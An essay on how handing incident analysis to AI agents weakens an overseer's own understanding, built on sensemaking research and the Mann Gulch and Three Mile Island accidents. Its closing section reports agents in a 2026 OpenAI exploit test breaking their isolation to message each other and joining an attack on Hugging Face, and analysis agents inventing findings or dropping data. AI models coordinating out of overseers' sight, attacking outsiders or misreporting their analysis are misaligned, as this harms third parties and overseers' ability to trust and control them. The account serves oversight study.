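# Delegating sensemaking to AI systems and keeping an independent human understanding of the situation

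## What sensemaking and situation awareness are, and what it means to hand them over

Sensemaking is working out what is going on by fitting observations to an explanation and revising the explanation as more observations come in. Nurses and pilots do it, and until recently they mostly had to do it themselves. An AI system can now do a large part of it for them. For example, an engineer at an online shop wants to know why its checkout page failed for forty minutes overnight. She doesn't open the several million lines of logs the servers wrote in that time. Instead, she asks an analysis agent, an AI system that reads such records and reports on them, what happened. According to its clear, one-page report, a colleague's configuration change at 02:04 cut the number of connections the shop could open to its database. Requests piled up, the payment service timed out, and customers made the queue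 longer by trying again, until the colleague undid the change at 02:41. She reads the report in three minutes, finds it convincing, and asks for a safety check on changes of that kind.

The engineer is the overseer here, the person who has to accept or reject the account and is responsible for what follows. The page of prose is a causal narrative, an account of what happened, in what order, and what caused what. Even if every line is correct, a morning reading the logs would have given her more than the narrative does. Research on sensemaking is a good guide to what else she would have gained.

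### Weick's version and Klein's

Phillips and Battaglia (2003), in *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills*, trace the topic's prominence to *Sensemaking in Organizations*, a 1995 book by the organisational theorist Karl Weick. Weick is interested in groups. In his view, their members act first, then look back at what they have done and agree on an account that makes it reasonable to themselves and to those they answer to. Weick (2020) reviewed his own definitions, which go back to 1969, and found that retrospect, plausibility and action among people recur in them.

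Weick puts plausibility ahead of accuracy, mostly to describe how people start acting in a confused situation. A group needs a story good enough to act on, and acting brings in information that waiting would not. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) quotes his contrast between laboratory problems, where the meaning is already there for the subject to find, and problems in the field, where it "awaits construction that might not happen or might go awry". However, a group can act for a long time on a story that is plausible but false.

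The psychologist Gary Klein and his co-workers began by studying individuals at work. In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) use the word "frame" for the perspective a person begins with, however thin, which may be a story, map, script or organisational diagram. The frame determines what counts as data, and the data in turn force changes in the frame. Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory* describes sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data.

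This departs from the usual picture, in which people start with data and derive understanding from them. Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, an essay for business readers with long extracts from a 2007 paper by Klein's group, gives an example from a Marine Corps exercise. A young sergeant saw an enemy tank take cover in the desert and reported one tank. A brigadier general watching the same ground saw the same tank, but he knew that tanks seldom operate alone. Guided by that frame, he looked where a second tank ought to be, found it, and went on in this way until he had located a camouflaged tank company and its logistics post.

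The theory grew out of naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people make decisions at work under time pressure and uncertainty, with high stakes and shifting goals. Klein, Hoffman and Militello (2016), in *Naturalistic Decision Making + Macrocognition*, describe the field as a community of practice and point out that standard textbooks omit many of the mental processes professionals care about. The field's main method is an interview in which the researcher asks about one hard incident, builds a timeline, goes back over it to ask what the person noticed and thought, and ends with what-if questions about where a less experienced person might have gone wrong. Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, used this method with US Army information operations officers, who plan messaging and influence campaigns. They also collected fourteen stories from colleagues who had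 got lost while driving, and reread older material on fire commanders, neonatal nurses and naval crews. This evidence is detailed and close to real work, but it relies heavily on what people remembered afterwards, and the theory's own developers did much of the interpreting.

### Six things people do with a frame

Phillips and Battaglia describe six moves and explain most of them with the example of a student pilot called Joe. He had planned a solo flight of about 45 minutes to an airport in the south, over towns and small airfields marked on his map.

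At first Joe elaborated his frame, the planned route, by matching each town below to the next stage of the plan. The first town looked rather large, but he supposed it had grown since the map was made. The first runway was 20 or 30 degrees off the heading on his map, but that did not bother him either.

About half an hour in, he passed over a runway that was more than 45 degrees off and began to question the frame. People use a frame to form expectations, and they usually start to doubt it when an expectation fails. At this stage a person knows only that something does not fit. The frame may be wrong, the situation may have changed, or the data may be bad.

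Joe checked his instruments, which showed him on course, and kept following them. This is preserving the frame, and it is often right because data are often bad. In this case, though, the directional gyroscope he relied on was off by about 20 degrees.

He never tried comparing frames, but neonatal nurses do it regularly. Commoncog reprints one nurse's account of a premature baby who had been doing well. The baby's monitor readings and blood pressure were fine, but she lay limp in her mother's arms, which was unlike her. Over the next few hours her colour turned grey and undigested food stayed in her stomach. The nurse kept open the possibility that the baby was healthy while she developed a second explanation, infection, and she checked each new sign against both. She knew the baby was in trouble before the laboratory confirmed the infection.

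Joe finally abandoned his frame at the Ohio River, where he could not explain away the bends in the river or the factory smokestacks on its banks. He had no other frame to replace it, so he looked for data to build one, which Phillips and Battaglia call seeking a frame. He matched the bends to his map and found that he was 30 to 40 miles east of his route. He then replaced the old frame with the new one, which they call "reframing", and planned a new course from there.

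Not every episode includes all six moves, and some people go through several frames in a row. In another case from Commoncog's extracts, an Army staff officer, Captain B., tried to understand a collision between two helicopters. He first blamed night-vision goggles, then bad weather, then the heavy load slung under one aircraft. He still could not explain why the loaded helicopter had flown at the back, where it did not belong. The facts did not all fit until he learned that a change of wind had forced the crews into an approach they had never rehearsed. Each explanation rested on a few facts, which Klein's group call anchors, and he replaced an explanation when he found a better anchor.

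Experts make the same sensemaking moves as novices, but they know more about their own field. Most of this knowledge is in fragments, such as rules of thumb and bits of cause and effect. Joe's belief that flat land in Ohio is farmed and therefore has no trees is one example. Phillips and Battaglia report on training Marine lieutenants with simulated ambushes, each built around a different trap. In a pilot study, practice on one trap did not help the trainees anticipate the next, even with the same terrain, players and mission. In the main study, ten lieutenants did significantly better on test scenarios whose trap they had already met in training. If that holds elsewhere, people learn to make sense of outages by working through outages, and a general course in critical thinking will not replace that practice.

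### Committing early, and testing

Klein's group claim that experts facing an ambiguous situation commit to a frame early, draw specific expectations from it, and watch for those expectations to fail. This contradicts the usual advice to keep an open mind and put off a conclusion. Someone who hasn't committed to a frame has no specific expectations, and so can't be surprised. According to Commoncog, Klein's group say that a single expert who works by keeping an open mind in a natural setting would refute the theory as it stands.

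Morrison and colleagues analyse Jenny Rudolph's study of 39 advanced anaesthesia residents. Each resident treated a simulated patient whose blood oxygen was falling because mucus had partly blocked the breathing tube. An asthma attack or a collapsed lung also looked plausible, though there was evidence against each. Rudolph found that the residents handled the problem in four ways.

| Way of working | Residents | Diagnoses considered (mean) | Times the favourite came up (mean) | Different treatment steps for a diagnosis (mean) | Solved the problem |
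|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| "Vagabond" | 17 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

The vagabonds are a problem for the advice to keep an open mind, because they raised more diagnoses than any other group and all of them failed. They jumped from one diagnosis to the next before a treatment could rule anything out. But the fixated residents, who committed early, all failed too. The adaptive residents considered more diagnoses than the fixated ones, and they stood out for how far they carried the treatment steps, each of which also served as a test. Part of that contrast is built in, since these habits helped define the groups. Still, the study is decent evidence for testing a guess properly, and much weaker evidence for guessing early.

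Morrison and colleagues built a computer model to show how fixation sets in. As a diagnosis comes to seem more plausible, the doctor gives less weight to outside cues. New information then does less to disturb the diagnosis, so it seems even more plausible and the doctor gives cues even less weight. The researchers still conclude that good problem solving needs loops of this kind. That makes sense, because a doctor who drops a diagnosis at the first contrary sign never finishes testing it.

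Sieck and colleagues looked directly for open-mindedness in eleven information operations specialists, five of whom counted as experts. The experts hedged less than the novices, with 0.16 qualifying words or phrases per idea against 0.27, and did not spread their attention over more story lines. This supports Klein's view only weakly, because the study had eleven participants and the p-value was 0.085. In the project as a whole, experts were much more likely than others to ask good questions about evidence that did not fit. Commoncog goes well beyond these findings by claiming in a heading that there is no such thing as confirmation bias, though its text acknowledges that people prefer confirming evidence. Its extracts also include a 1998 study by Patterson, Woods and colleagues, in which intelligence analysts who happened to start with misleading articles often carried the distortion through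 the rest of their analysis because the first frame guided every later search.

An overseer who reads an AI-written narrative first is in much the same position as those analysts. She has committed early to a frame she did not build and has not yet tested.

### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is the result of successful sensemaking. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels. At the first, a person perceives what matters, such as checkout requests timing out. At the second, she understands what it means, for example that the database has no connections left and the payment service is waiting for one. At the third, she anticipates what will happen, for example that the same failure will return with Friday's sale if the connection limit stays low. People don't have to reach the levels in order, as Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* explains, and someone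 who understands the situation is better off than someone who reads data from a screen without knowing what they mean.

Endsley treats situation awareness as a state of knowledge and calls the process of reaching it situation assessment. Phillips and Battaglia also separate state from process, but they avoid her term because to them it suggests that data arrive by themselves and pass through stages until they become understanding. They think people actively select and define their data. Endsley has replied, in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, that criticisms of her model rest on misreadings. Both sides accept the distinction between state and process, which matters more to an overseer than their disagreement.

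A narrative can convey much of the state. After reading for three minutes, the engineer could answer questions at all three levels, perhaps better than a colleague who had spent an hour in the logs. But the state goes out of date as soon as the situation changes. If checkout slows again at noon, she has to work out whether this is the same fault, a new one, or a sign that last night's explanation was wrong. For that she needs the process, which she has not been through. People can lose track of events without AI, as a fire crew did at Mann Gulch in 1949 and reactor operators did at Three Mile Island in 1979. Experiments on automation have measured what happens to awareness when a machine takes over parts of the work.

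### Gathering, explaining and acting

The engineer could hand over three jobs. She could have the agent gather the data, by finding the log lines from those forty minutes and putting them in time order, and interpret them herself. She could have it explain the data, as she did. Or she could let it act, and undo the configuration change on its own at two in the morning. Delegated sensemaking means handing over the explaining, so that the overseer takes an AI system's account of what happened and why instead of building one from the raw record. In *Sensemaking AI*, Comes (2026) describes the extreme case, in which AI systems collect and analyse the data, choose the best option and carry it out. She calls this an "optimisation cascade" and contrasts it with the human cycle, in which people revise their idea of the problem, and of what they want, as they go along.

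The three jobs are hard to separate in practice. If frames determine what counts as data, an agent that picks two hundred log lines out of several million has already applied a frame, and an engineer who reads only those lines has adopted part of an explanation without being shown one. Comes similarly argues that when AI filters and prioritises information, it is already taking part in sensemaking.

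People also learn about a situation by acting on it. Phillips and Battaglia describe the commander of a naval air-defence ship who could not tell whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. He locked his weapon sights on it, and when the pilot turned away, the commander judged the aircraft hostile but not an immediate threat. The more experienced officers in their study probed the situation like this, while the novices only received messages. An engineer does the same when she restarts one server to see whether the errors follow it. If an AI agent restarts the server for her, she may never learn that the errors did not follow it.

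For one thing, she doesn't learn from the page which explanations were discarded or why. Had she worked through the logs herself, she might have first suspected that a burst of traffic had swamped the shop, then dropped the idea after twenty minutes when the visitor counts turned out normal. She would then know that traffic had been a serious candidate and which fact ruled it out. If someone later told her that the visitor counter had been faulty that night, she would see at once that the question was open again, but someone who had only read the page would not. Captain B.'s final story of the collision also leaves out the explanations he rejected, night-vision goggles and bad weather, and his reasons for rejecting them.

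She should ask the agent to list the explanations it rejected, though the list won't show how close each one came unless it includes the evidence. Guan and Rieh (2026), in *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*, propose a shared workspace that keeps competing interpretations side by side, each linked to its evidence, until people decide between them. This is a position paper and does not test the design. Guan and Rieh argue persuasively that when an AI system does the interpreting, people may not see how it chose sources, weighed evidence and handled conflicts, or what it left out. Their own work then shrinks to judging whether the output is plausible, a test that a fluent account passes easily.

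A finished account also leaves out the surprises. Suppose a handful of timeouts appear in the logs at 02:02, two minutes before the configuration change. An engineer scrolling through would probably stop there, because a cause should come before its effect. The agent may have treated those lines as background noise, perhaps correctly, and given the reader an account with nothing odd in it. Sieck and colleagues found that sensemaking usually starts with an anomaly, or with uncertainty that contradicts expectations. Captain B. stopped once every fact he had fitted his story. The reader of a finished account starts at that point, so she has little to prompt any sensemaking of her own.

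The sense of what is missing is the hardest thing to pass on. Someone who knows the shop's systems and looks for the logs of its second data centre will notice if that centre recorded nothing between 02:00 and 02:20, because she expected lines there. An agent can report such a gap if it checks for one. If it doesn't, the page it writes will read just as smoothly, because it is based only on the lines that exist. In the nurse's case, even an agent that checked the monitor readings for gaps would have had none to report. Her first sign of trouble was that a baby she knew well had gone limp, and at that hour no monitor showed anything wrong.

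## Mann Gulch and Three Mile Island: two ways of losing track of a situation

The firefighters at Mann Gulch and the reactor operators at Three Mile Island did all their own sensemaking, and they could see the flames or read the gauges themselves. The Mann Gulch crew ended up with no explanation they could act on together, while the Three Mile Island operators kept to a wrong explanation for more than two hours.

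### Mann Gulch, 5 August 1949

The US Forest Service sent smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute in to remote fires, to a small fire in Montana on a day when the temperature reached 97°F. Fifteen men landed at 4:10 p.m. Their radio's parachute failed to open, and the radio smashed on the ground. They joined a ranger, Jim Harrison, who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours.

*The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) retells the story of the Mann Gulch fire from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. The crew and the spotters on the plane expected what the crew called a "10:00 fire", one they could surround by ten o'clock the next morning. The men collected their supplies, ate supper, and set off to surround the fire at about 5:10 p.m.

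The foreman, Wagner Dodge, scouted ahead with Harrison and came back worried that the thick forest could become a death trap. He told his second in command, William Hellman, to lead the men across to the north side of the gulch and along the slope towards the river. Dodge and Harrison then ate quickly, and Dodge caught up with the crew at 5:40. Fire was burning on the opposite slope, but one of the men, David Navon, was taking photographs. In Weick's reading, Dodge's meal and Navon's picture-taking reassured the others that the fire could not be serious, although it looked intense.

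Then Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead and was coming towards them. He turned the crew round and led them at an angle up a very steep hillside. The others hadn't seen the fire cross, so they knew only that their foreman was taking them away from the river, where they expected to be safe. They were soon in grass two and a half feet high, with 30-foot flames behind them moving at 610 feet a minute, about seven miles an hour. Dodge yelled at them to drop their tools, then lit a fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down where it had burned.

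The idea was sound, because the main fire would have nothing left to burn there. But no one joined Dodge. Hellman seems to have answered, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here", and the men all ran for the ridge. Dodge lay down in the ashes and lived. Two of the runners, Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey, got through a crevice in the ridge unburned. The other thirteen died. The official time of the disaster, 5:56, comes from Harrison's watch, whose hands had melted in place.

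### Why nobody followed Dodge

Weick argues that the crew lost its explanation of what was happening and its organisation at the same time, and that each loss made the other worse. Normally the foreman walked in front, sized up the fire and picked escape routes. The second in command walked at the back, repeated the orders and checked that the men had understood them. When Dodge sent Hellman to the front, nobody took over at the back. The gaps between the men widened, and Navon tried to take the lead. Hellman was more used to passing on orders than to finding a way to safety.

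In Weick's view, the order to drop tools did more damage. A fire crew running from a fire without its shovels no longer has an obvious job, and its foreman no longer has an obvious right to command. By then, noise and smoke also kept the men from checking their impressions with one another. Weick calls the result a "cosmology episode", in which people feel that the world is no longer orderly and lose both their sense of what is happening and the means to rebuild it. He borrows Freud's idea that people panic because their group has fallen apart, though others had thought the panic came first.

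The student pilot Joe, who got lost on his way south, also had to give up one frame before he had another, but he had a map and enough fuel to give him time to think. Dodge's men had a few minutes at most, and his order made sense only to someone who knew that the fire had cut off the river, that it would probably catch them before the ridge, and that burned grass would protect them. Dodge had no time to explain this. A crew that trusted him might have obeyed without an explanation, but these men hardly knew him. To them, he was starting a second fire in the middle of their only escape route.

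Weick suggests four things that might keep a group going when this happens. The first is skill at improvising with whatever is at hand. People under pressure usually fall back on their most practised habits, which makes Dodge's invention surprising. Most of his experience was in timber, where an escape fire burns too slowly and uses too much oxygen, and there is no evidence that he had read about the technique. But he knew that a fire needs fuel, and he saw how to remove the fuel.

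Weick also recommends a "virtual role system", in which each member keeps the whole crew's jobs in mind and can take over any that falls vacant. A smokejumper who had been imagining himself in Dodge's place might have been less puzzled by the escape fire. Weick uses "attitude of wisdom" to mean an awareness that one has never seen exactly this event before. The smokejumpers' success made that awareness harder to maintain, since a crew that puts out every fire while it is small learns little about large ones.

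His last suggestion is respectful interaction, in which people take one another's reports seriously, report honestly themselves, and don't discard their own perceptions to fit in. He gives the example of Sallee and Rumsey, who stayed together. Just past the crevice, Rumsey collapsed into a juniper bush, where he would soon have burned. Sallee stopped and stood silently beside him until he got up, and they ran on to a rock slide. Weick contrasts them with the copilot in the Tenerife air disaster, who suspected that another airliner was on the runway ahead but said nothing as his captain began to take off.

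### How far to trust the account

These suggestions are plausible, but they rest on only three survivors. Weick also interprets Dodge's behavior in two ways, so the example gives little support to either interpretation. In one passage Dodge stays calm because he still thinks of the crew as a group, and in another he goes "his own individual way" and lives because he improvised.

The record of the fire has problems. Dodge died five years after it, so when Maclean began collecting documents in 1976, Sallee and Rumsey were the only living witnesses. They went back to the gulch with him in 1978. He compared their memories with physical traces, such as a cross that marked where Dodge lit his fire, and found that the two men remembered the time before they reached safety less accurately than the time after. In 1951 a member of the Forest Service's inquiry had persuaded both men to change their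 testimony about when key events happened. Another recovered watch had stopped at 5:42. Maclean built his timeline of the last sixteen minutes partly by running mathematical models of fire spread backwards until they fitted the reports.

Weick describes these difficulties but still considers the evidence strong, because Maclean combined interviews, archives, physical traces and models. That combination is reasonable support for the sequence of events, but much weaker support for the thoughts Weick attributes to the crew, most of whom died within the hour. He infers from their actions that they were confused, but some of them may have understood their position well enough and decided that the ridge gave them a better chance. The Forest Service's emergency guidelines included getting to the top of a ridge, where there is less to burn, and two of the men who tried it survived. According to the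 Forest Service inquiry, the rest would have survived if they had followed Dodge's order. Even if that is right, the men didn't know it when they had to choose.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania developed over hours, and instruments recorded much of it. Water flowed around the reactor's uranium core, picked up heat and carried it to the steam generators. The plant kept this water at about 2,155 pounds per square inch so that it would not boil. A tank called the pressurizer, roughly half full of water with steam above, controlled the pressure. Operators also used the water level in this tank to judge how full the whole system was. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened when the pressure rose too high, and operators could close a separate block valve if the relief valve stuck open.

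President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and college president. Its report, *The Need For Change* (1979), reconstructs the night almost minute by minute. Shortly after 4:00 a.m. the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, the relief valve opened as it should, and the reactor shut itself down. Thirteen seconds into the accident the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open.

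A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. The plant had installed this light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. When a relief valve stuck at the Beznau reactor in Switzerland in 1974, the control room had a mechanical indicator of the valve's actual position, and the operators reportedly found the fault in about three minutes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, told American plants about that incident six months after Three Mile Island, in its *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences* (1979).

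Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. The water level in the pressurizer kept rising, at first because the pumps were adding more water than was escaping through the valve. Later, water began to boil inside the reactor, and the steam pushed liquid water up into the pressurizer, so the level there was high even as the system emptied.

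The operators concluded that there was too much water. Their training had taught them never to let the system "go solid", or fill up completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control and equipment might be damaged. Edward Frederick, one of the two operators at the controls, shut down one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew then began draining water too. According to the President's Commission, the core would have escaped damage, even with the stuck valve, if they had left the pumps alone.

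### The readings that did not fit

For the next two hours the operators had plenty of evidence against an overfilled system.

| Time | What the instruments showed | What was causing it | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first minutes | Pressure falling while the pressurizer level rose | Water escaping from the system | Went by the level and cut the injection |
| First two hours | Up to 285°F in the drain pipe from the relief valve | Steam and water flowing through the open valve | Put it down to a small, familiar leak and leftover heat |
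| 4:11 | High water in the sump, the drainage pit under the reactor building | Water overflowing from the tank the valve drained into | Later turned off the sump pumps |
| About 4:20 | More neutrons than normal in the core | Steam bubbles pushing water away from the fuel | Missed its meaning |
| About 4:20 | Rising heat and pressure in the reactor building | Steam coming out of the drain tank | Turned on coolers and fans |
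| After 5:00 | Main coolant pumps shaking hard | Pumps moving steam as well as water | Shut them down to protect them |

The drain pipe is the clearest case of explaining a reading away. The operators were so used to a hot pipe that a very hot one no longer stood out. One written procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But one of the valves had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, testified that he had seen about 198°F in earlier logs and remembered readings just over 200. He also knew that the relief valve had opened at the start, and he expected the pipe to take a while to cool. He remembered that night's reading as about 230°F, well below the recorded peak.

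The crew dealt with most of the other signs one at a time, and several of their responses were sensible. For example, when Frederick learned that the sump held more than six feet of water, he recommended stopping the sump pumps so that they would not send possibly radioactive water out of the building. But he did not know where the water came from, and stopping the pumps did not explain the leak. A single fault, a stuck-open relief valve, would have explained the water, the hot pipe, the steam in the building and the shaking pumps.

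George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and noticed the central contradiction, a very high pressurizer level together with low pressure. He had never seen this before, and the operators agreed that it was new to them too, both at the plant and in simulator training. They knew their frame had failed to predict what they were seeing, but nobody closed the block valve for another hour and a half.

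### Who closed the block valve

Someone closed the valve at 6:22, and the pressure began to recover. The President's Commission did not determine who deserved the credit. Leland Rogers, who worked for the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, remembered asking on a conference call shortly after 6:00 whether the valve was shut. He heard Kunder send a man to check, and then heard that it was shut. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and also that he and his colleagues closed it because they could think of nothing else to do.

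The arriving supervisor was probably Brian Mehler, whom the NRC interviewed seven weeks later (*IE TMI Investigation Interview of Mr. Brian A. Mehler*, 1979). He reached the control room at about 5:45 or 6:00 and saw that the pressurizer was full but the pressure was only about 900 pounds per square inch. He concluded that there was steam in the pipes leading from the reactor. He thought the low pressure meant that either the pressurizer's heaters were off or the system had a leak.

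He checked both. The heaters' circuit breakers often tripped, so a colleague inspected them and found them all in order. Mehler called up the drain-pipe temperatures on the computer. The reading for the relief valve was about 26 degrees higher than those for two neighbouring safety valves. He told the shift foreman to close the block valve, and the pressure started to rise.

A newcomer to a control room in trouble will not necessarily find the fault. Kunder arrived an hour before Mehler, saw the same contradiction and did not find the valve. Mehler had not spent two hours getting used to a hot pipe, and he started from the low pressure, while the crew had built their explanation on the high level. His approach also differed in that he named two possible causes and had a quick way to test each.

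He may also have had better evidence. The crew told him that they had called up the same temperatures earlier and seen no difference between the valves. Mehler guessed that the pipes fed into a common line, so the escaping steam had at first heated all the sensors alike, but he stressed that this was only a guess. His timing is also uncertain, and he could not remember the crew running a large coolant pump shortly before seven, although the investigator's chart showed that they had.

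Closing the valve stopped the leak, but Mehler still misjudged how much water had been lost. He thought the plant was fairly stable and that the only task left was to vent the steam from the pipes. He was arranging to enter the reactor building with a colleague and vent it by hand when radiation alarms made that impossible. According to the President's Commission, nobody restarted the emergency injection for almost an hour after the valve was shut. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the twelve-foot core may have been out of the water. The Commission later estimated that about 90 percent of the fuel rods had failed.

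### The rehearsal at Davis-Besse

Another crew had already made the same mistake. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. According to an NRC summary, the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency injection. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and the incident had no serious consequences.

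Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, argues in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014) that both crews did what Babcock & Wilcox had taught them. The manufacturer's simulator course stressed control of the injection so heavily that a trainee who let the system overfill would fail the exam. All five licensed operators at Davis-Besse went along with the decision to cut the injection. Derivan recalls that they were reluctant to turn it back on even after they understood why the level was so high. Mehler's colleagues were just as slow to restore it, and in both control rooms people found the open valve before they gave up the rule that had led them to cut the injection.

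That rule wrongly assumed that pressure and pressurizer level always move in the same direction. They fall together when a pipe full of water breaks, but a leak from the steam space at the top of the pressurizer makes the pressure fall while the level rises. Derivan quotes memos exchanged at Babcock & Wilcox in November 1977. An engineer named Kelly, worried by the Davis-Besse incident, suggested clearer guidance for operators. A colleague named Walters replied that the crew had responded correctly given their training, and that he and the training department assumed pressure and level would move in the same direction.

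The President's Commission found that more than a year before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had written that the Davis-Besse event would quite possibly have uncovered the core if it had happened at full power. An NRC official pointed to the danger in January 1978, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority analysed the combination of falling pressure and rising water level. None of these warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island. A visitor from another plant might have known about Davis-Besse, but most people trained by the manufacturer would have had the same wrong idea as the operators.

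### Operator error and hindsight

Other inquiries attributed the accident to operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause. It pointed to poor training, confusing procedures, lessons nobody had passed on, and a control room badly suited to an accident. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the trivial ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel", the operator Craig Faust testified. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind and at one point jammed.

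Derivan thinks the investigators still let the operators take the blame. He accuses both the Kemeny commission and the NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, of avoiding the fact that the manufacturer did not understand its own plant, and he suspects that a coming lawsuit was part of the reason. He offers no direct evidence that the investigators decided to hold back, and he is wrong that the Kemeny report names operator error as the fundamental cause. He does have a point about the report's wording, since its preface calls inappropriate actions by operators and supervisors "the major cause of the accident", which is easy to quote without the pages that follow. But the commission also found the same lack of understanding among the plant's suppliers and at the NRC, which is close to what Derivan says it left out.

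Hindsight distorts the story in another way. Readers of the table above already know that the valve was open, and the table leaves out nearly all of the hundred alarms. The operators had to pick out the few signs it lists while they dealt with other faults, including a pair of closed valves that had kept backup water from the steam generators for the first eight minutes. The investigators had six months of analysis behind them when they wrote that the falling pressure "should have clearly alerted the operators".

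Still, some of what went wrong was recognizable without hindsight. Engineers had described this trap before the accident, the written procedures included the temperature limits, and Mehler worked out during the accident that there might be a leak. The manufacturer and the regulator are mainly responsible for the failure to act on the engineers' warnings, since they had more than a year to do so. It is much harder to say how quickly a well-trained crew in that control room would have identified the valve as the problem.

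### No story, and the wrong story

Both accidents began with people holding on to a wrong explanation and finding innocent reasons for what didn't fit. The smokejumpers believed they were facing a 10:00 fire. Within minutes the fire made that impossible to believe, and they had no other explanation to replace it. The operators' explanation could last much longer because no single reading forced them to give it up. They could attribute a hot pipe to a leaky valve and set aside the water in the sump until someone found out where it came from.

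The two crews therefore needed different help. Dodge's men needed to learn that the river was cut off and why burned ground was safe, or else to trust a foreman who knew. Another correct order would not have helped them. The Three Mile Island operators already had an explanation of what was happening, and their roles still worked. Zewe's crew followed procedures and protected equipment throughout. They needed someone to take the possibility of a leak seriously enough to test it. Calm and good teamwork would not have been enough, since the five operators at Davis-Besse had agreed with one another and been wrong.

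The operators at Three Mile Island had the gauges in front of them and interpreted the readings themselves, but they still misread the plant for hours. Seeing the raw record is therefore not enough, and an overseer who distrusts an AI-written narrative can't assume that her own reading of the logs will be right. The two accidents don't show whether an AI system would have done better, or how often people who rely on one will lose track. Both are famous because they went badly, so they also don't show how often crews recover unaided.

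Mann Gulch suggests a narrower worry, that people might refuse to follow an AI system's correct instruction because they can't see the reason for it. The comparison is closest when the overseer has to act within minutes. Unlike Dodge's crew, the engineer reading about last night's outage has all morning to ask for reasons.

At Three Mile Island, an analysis agent that trusted the indicator light would have reported a closed valve, as the operators did. It might have noticed the pipe temperature sooner, since it could have compared every reading with every written limit. But it would have depended on what people had written down. In March 1979 the files at Babcock & Wilcox contained the warnings about Davis-Besse, but also Walters's reply and a training programme built on the same mistake.

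## How well AI reconstructs an incident: two cases from 2026

Two cases from 2026 give some idea of how well AI agents can reconstruct an incident from its records. In one, three investigators relied on analysis agents to explain an attack whose records would have taken them years to read, and they published a list of what went wrong. In the other, researchers gave AI models the logs from a completed human investigation and measured how much of the investigation the models could reconstruct.

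### Ten thousand novels in six days

In July 2026 OpenAI ran its models through ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test the ability to break into software. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders study what the agents had done and why: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the incident and the weaknesses of their methods.

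They had six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. The raw record consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's reasoning and actions, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts alone are as long as about 10,000 typical novels. Three people each reading a novel a day would need about nine years to read them all.

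The investigators gave most of the reading to analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells to the public. They used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The investigators did much of this work in sweeps. To find out whether any agent had thought of alerting a human, for example, they had the model go through every transcript in stretches short enough for it to read at once. For each stretch, it listed the relevant entries, explained what was happening, and rated each entry's importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, checked some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions with the most noteworthy anecdotes. The investigators read these write-ups, as well as many board messages and parts of many transcripts, though an agent had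 usually chosen which parts of the transcripts they read.

By the time an anecdote reached a person, AI had selected it twice and described it twice. If a frame determines what counts as data, as Klein's group hold, the investigators' data had already passed through two frames. This mattered less when a sweep found few enough passages for a person to read. The sweep about alerting humans, for example, produced only ten hits, of which three to six were real. Nobody could read all the passages for behaviour that turned up in hundreds of transcripts.

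### The errors they caught

Some of the errors were simple. An agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time, as a chart can look finished even when data is missing. Another agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. It found some real conflicts between the attacking agents, but many of its claims did not hold up when checked.

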